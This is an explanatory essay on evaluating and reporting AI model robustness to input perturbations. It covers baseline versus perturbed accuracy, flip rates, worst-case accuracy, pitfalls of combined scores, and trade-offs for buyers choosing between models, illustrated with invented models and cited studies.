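The two accuracies come first because a drop is hard to interpret without them. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 0.6B scored 0.0% both on the original wording and on average across all wordings, while GPT-4o scored 19.8% and 17.4%. A table showing only the drops would rank the Qwen model above GPT-4o.

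An evaluator who tests several perturbed versions also has to state how they combined the results into one figure. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 80.6% with the original wording. Its average accuracy over all wordings was 77.3%, which is 3.3 points lower, but taking its most common answer to each question gave 82.1%, which is 1.5 points higher.

Reporting breaks and repairs shows changes that cancel out in the accuracy figure. In that second comparison, GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by only 1.5 points, yet its most common answer differed from its original answer on 12.7% of the questions.

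The flip rate among wrong answers shows whether a model repeats its mistakes. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, argue that between two models with similar accuracy, the one that keeps making the same mistakes is preferable. This consistency helps only if someone can identify the mistakes. Without an answer key, people may take agreement as a sign of correctness. In the finance study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, accepting only highly consistent answers would have cut the error rate by only about a third. They recommend publishing the error rate among accepted answers, the share of all errors that get accepted, and the share of accepted errors in which the model repeats exactly the same wrong answer. This last figure should be given for each perturbation, because it was 100% for reordered options and 68% for paraphrases.

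Readers can see from the chance level that T's 31% is only 6 points better than guessing, and from the intervals that typos may not have lowered S's accuracy at all.

Repeating the original test shows how many grades change without the perturbation. Typos changed 5% of S's grades, but repeating the test without typos changed 3%. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, repeated its whole evaluation three times. Accuracy varied much less between runs than it fell when people reworded the questions, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the drop.

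Finally, the report has to specify the perturbations exactly. Tran points out that researchers keep writing their own versions of the same perturbation, and that small differences between them make results hard to compare. Tran's software therefore gives fixed definitions for 68 perturbations. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) likewise recommends using a fixed set of variants defined in the paper, and reporting every result when the same prompt has been graded in more than one way.

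A general label such as "consistent" can hide large differences between perturbations. When Nalbandyan and colleagues changed only the random seed, which controls the randomness in a model's word choice, Qwen-2 7B was the most consistent of nine models on MMLU-Pro. On average, 92.5% of pairs of its answers to the same question agreed, although its accuracy was only 44.6%. When they changed the prompt instead, agreement fell to 49.1% and the model ranked seventh in consistency.

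### Plotting both accuracies

A scatter plot shows each model's accuracy and its drop together. Baseline accuracy goes on the horizontal axis and perturbed accuracy on the vertical axis, with the same scale on both. A diagonal line marks no change, so a model's vertical distance below it is its drop. R is 10 points below the line, S is 1 point below it, and T is on it, towards the bottom left corner.

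Lines at 25% on both axes mark chance accuracy and make it clear that T's position on the diagonal doesn't show robustness. Each point also needs error bars. If the evaluator used several perturbations, each model gets one point per perturbation, and its points form a vertical column because they share a baseline. A long column means that the model's accuracy is much higher under some perturbations than under others.

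A model above and to the right of another is more accurate in both conditions. A model above and to the left, such as S compared with R, is less accurate on the original test but more accurate on the perturbed one. A buyer faces a trade-off only in the second case.

### Choosing between models

If one model is more accurate in both conditions, a buyer who wants correct answers should prefer it, however large its drop. R beats T by 59 points without typos and by 49 with them, so it gives more correct answers whatever share of the inputs contains typos. For the same reason, a buyer should prefer o4-mini to phi4-mini on Golsefid's maths test, even though o4-mini has a slightly larger drop.

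The rule covers only the conditions tested. If a model's accuracy falls steeply under mild typos, it may fall below that of a less sensitive model under heavier ones, so a buyer who expects worse inputs should test the models on them.

R and S present a real trade-off, since R is 6 points better without typos and S is 3 points better with them. If the buyer can estimate how many inputs will contain typos, the two accuracies can be weighted accordingly:

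expected accuracy = baseline accuracy − (share of inputs perturbed × drop)

For R this is 90 − 10 × share, and for S it is 84 − 1 × share. The two are equal when the share is 6/9, or two thirds:

| Share of inputs with typos | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| 50% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| 67% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 83.1% |

R is the better choice unless more than two thirds of inputs contain typos, even though its drop is ten times as large. In general, the break-even share is the difference in baseline accuracy divided by the difference in drop. With several kinds of perturbation, the buyer multiplies the drop from each kind by the share of inputs that have it, then subtracts the results from the baseline accuracy. This assumes that no input has more than one kind.

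The break-even share is uncertain because the accuracies used to calculate it are uncertain. S's 3-point lead with typos has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the errors are independent, so S may have no true lead. R would then be at least as good at any share. If S's true lead were 6 points, the break-even share would fall to a half.

Weighting works well when mistakes are similarly serious and the buyer knows roughly what the inputs will look like. Where some level of failure is unacceptable, it is better to set a minimum accuracy first and compare sensitivity only among the models that pass. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service.

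The minimum should apply to perturbed accuracy as well as baseline accuracy. With a minimum of 75% in both conditions, R and S pass, T fails, and S ranks first on sensitivity. With a minimum of 82%, R fails because its accuracy with typos is 80%. The evaluator should set the minimum before seeing the results, since moving it by a few points can change the winner. A cautious buyer can also require the lower end of each interval to meet the minimum, so that a model doesn't pass by luck. S would then fail at 82%, because the interval for its accuracy with typos starts at 81%.

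### The accuracy cost of robust image models

Developers of adversarially trained image classifiers usually report accuracy on ordinary images and under attack, but not how accurate an ordinary classifier would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 such models. The attacks change pixels slightly to cause mistakes, with a limit on either the change to each pixel or the total change.

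| Images and attack limit | Models | Mean accuracy, ordinary images | Mean accuracy, under attack | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to ordinary model of same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

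The gaps are differences in accuracy on ordinary images only, in percentage points. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

The last column better estimates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs or more training data. It is still approximate, since Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design for about half of the models. Counting only exact matches narrows the gap on CIFAR-100 to 14.0 points, but only 10 of the 38 models had an exact match. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because all 30 models had one. The accuracies of the ordinary models come from published sources, so differences in training or testing may account for part of any gap.

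Bunzel deliberately reports the accuracy gap and the accuracy under attack separately, arguing that any combined score hides information. A buyer who reads that a robust model scores 84% on ordinary images can't tell whether robustness lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10, which could change the decision. The argument is sound, but the comparison omits the ordinary models' accuracy under attack, which a buyer would also need.

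The most robust ImageNet model scores 78.8% on ordinary images and 62.1% under attack, while the best ordinary model scores 91.0% on ordinary images. If the ordinary model gets everything wrong under attack, the robust model gives more right answers overall when more than 16% of images are attacks. If a mistake under attack also does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust model becomes the better choice at about 2%. Both thresholds rise if the ordinary model keeps some of its accuracy under attack. A single robustness score would require assuming the same attack rate and the same relative harm for every buyer.

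### What single numbers hide

Worst-case accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly in every version tested, is one of the better single numbers to report because a model can't score well on it by repeating wrong answers. T, for example, answers only 30.4% of questions correctly both with and without typos, compared with 77% for R and 81% for S.

Goliakova and colleagues proposed worst-case accuracy because average accuracy can't distinguish a model that is always right on half the questions from one with a 50% chance on every question. Worst-case accuracy is 50% for the first model and close to zero for the second if each question has many versions. In their tests, worst-case accuracy explained 92% of the variation in how often answers fluctuated and 96% of the variation in original accuracy when they used a small set of rearranged options.

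Worst-case accuracy does not show whether a model gets a question wrong in every version or only in some. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly in all ten versions. On each of the remaining questions, one model is wrong in every version and the other is right in nine of the ten. Both have a worst-case accuracy of 60%, but their average accuracies are 60% and 96%, so reporting both measures distinguishes them.

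Like the fluctuation rate, worst-case accuracy gets worse as the evaluator tests more versions. If a model has an independent 95% chance of being right on each version of every item, its worst-case accuracy is 90% with two versions, 60% with ten and 29% with 24. Ordinary variation between runs also lowers the score. An evaluator can estimate this effect by repeating the unchanged question as many times as there are versions.

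A less strict measure requires a model to answer only some of the versions correctly. *MERGE* (2025), which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, gradually raised the required share. Once models had to be right on more than about half of the variants, most scored below their accuracy on the original items.

Cavalin and colleagues plot this as a curve, with the required share on one axis and the share of questions that meet it on the other. Worst-case accuracy is the point on the curve where every version must be answered correctly. If one right answer in ten versions is enough, random guessing would meet the requirement on 94% of four-option questions. At such low requirements, most of the eight models in the study scored below the guessing baseline on three of the four benchmarks, probably because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version never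 gets one right. Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to at least one version as a sign of hidden knowledge, which is safer for their open-ended questions than it would be for multiple choice.

Cavalin and colleagues also reduce the curve to an index by multiplying the area under it by a measure of how closely it follows a perfect model's curve. The area nearly equals average accuracy over all versions, so it adds little information about consistency. The closeness measure can add some, depending on how the distance between the curves is calculated. If the distance is the sum of the gaps between them, this measure also equals average accuracy, and the index ranks models almost exactly as average accuracy would.

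Averaging accuracy and steadiness causes a more serious problem, because a model can make up for poor accuracy by not changing. Suppose an evaluator defines steadiness as 100 minus the drop and takes a simple average:

(baseline + 100 − (baseline − perturbed)) / 2 = (100 + perturbed) / 2

If a score averages baseline accuracy and steadiness (100 minus the drop in accuracy) with equal weights, the baseline cancels out and the score is only perturbed accuracy on a different scale. If steadiness gets more than half the weight, higher baseline accuracy lowers the score for the same perturbed accuracy. For example, with a weight of two thirds on steadiness, a model that always answers "B" and is 25% accurate with or without typos gets 75. A model that falls from 60% to 25% gets 63, even though it is just as accurate with typos and 35 points more accurate without them.

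Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could have an excellent average. They treat safety as a separate constraint and advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their application.

Multiplying the two qualities, or scaling accuracy down for inconsistency as *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) does, makes it harder for a weak model to win. It still hides why a model got its score. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues, who wanted the metric to suit the user, proposed a combined score for platforms with many uses. It is based on a model's accuracy with its best prompt and its average accuracy across prompts:

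combined score = best accuracy × (1 − (best accuracy − average accuracy))

A model with a best accuracy of 80% and an average of 60% scores 0.64, and so does a model that gets 64% with every prompt. The first is much better for a team that can fix its prompt, and the second is better for a platform whose users write their own. Publishing both the best and average accuracies lets each group choose the right model.

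### When sensitivity is the result

Sometimes the effect of the perturbation is what the evaluator wants to know, and a ranking by accuracy would not answer the question.

To test whether a model has memorised a published benchmark, an evaluator can rewrite the questions without making them harder and measure the drop in accuracy. The evaluator then does the same with new, unpublished questions for comparison. If accuracy drops by 6 points on the published questions and 1 point on the new ones, the extra 5 points are evidence of memorisation. The evaluator could report that accuracy depended more on the original wording for the published questions than for the new ones, and give the intervals.

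Researchers looking for the mechanism behind an error can report that swapping two specific letters changed a model's answers on 18 of 100 questions, without claiming that the model is good or bad overall.

In a test of equal treatment, the result is the difference between groups, such as "changing the patient's gender changed the recommendation in 3% of cases, compared with 1% when we repeated the same prompt". The evaluator should still report the quality of the recommendations for each group.

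The wording should not turn a finding about change into one about quality. "Changed least" does not mean "most reliable". For the three invented models, these would be fair and unfair conclusions:

| Supported by the results | Too strong |
|---|---|
| Typos had no measurable effect on T's accuracy, which was 31% in both conditions | T is the most robust model |
| S's drop was not significant, and a drop of up to 2.4 points is consistent with the data | Typos don't affect S |
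| R lost more accuracy to typos than S did | R is less reliable than S |

Claims about groups of models need the same care. Rauba and colleagues tested medical and non-medical roles and suggested that smaller models are less robust than larger ones, but one of the small models, Phi-3-mini, showed no significant change for any role. It would be more accurate to say that irrelevant roles shifted the replies of some small models, without implying anything about whether the replies were right.

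### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can check a claim that one model is more robust than another with these questions:

- Should the right answer have stayed the same, and did anyone check that it did?
- Does the paper give each model's accuracy before and after the perturbation, along with the chance level?
- How many right answers did the perturbation break, and how many wrong ones did it repair?
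- Could the model have scored well by giving the same answer to everything?
- How often do grades change when the same input is repeated?
- Does the interval for the difference between the models' drops exclude zero?
- Did every model face the same versions, prompt settings and grading, and could someone else reproduce them?
- Does the order survive another reasonable measure, or a comparison with models of similar baseline accuracy?
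- If the paper recommends a model, is that model more accurate in both conditions? If not, what minimum accuracy or mix of inputs justifies the choice?
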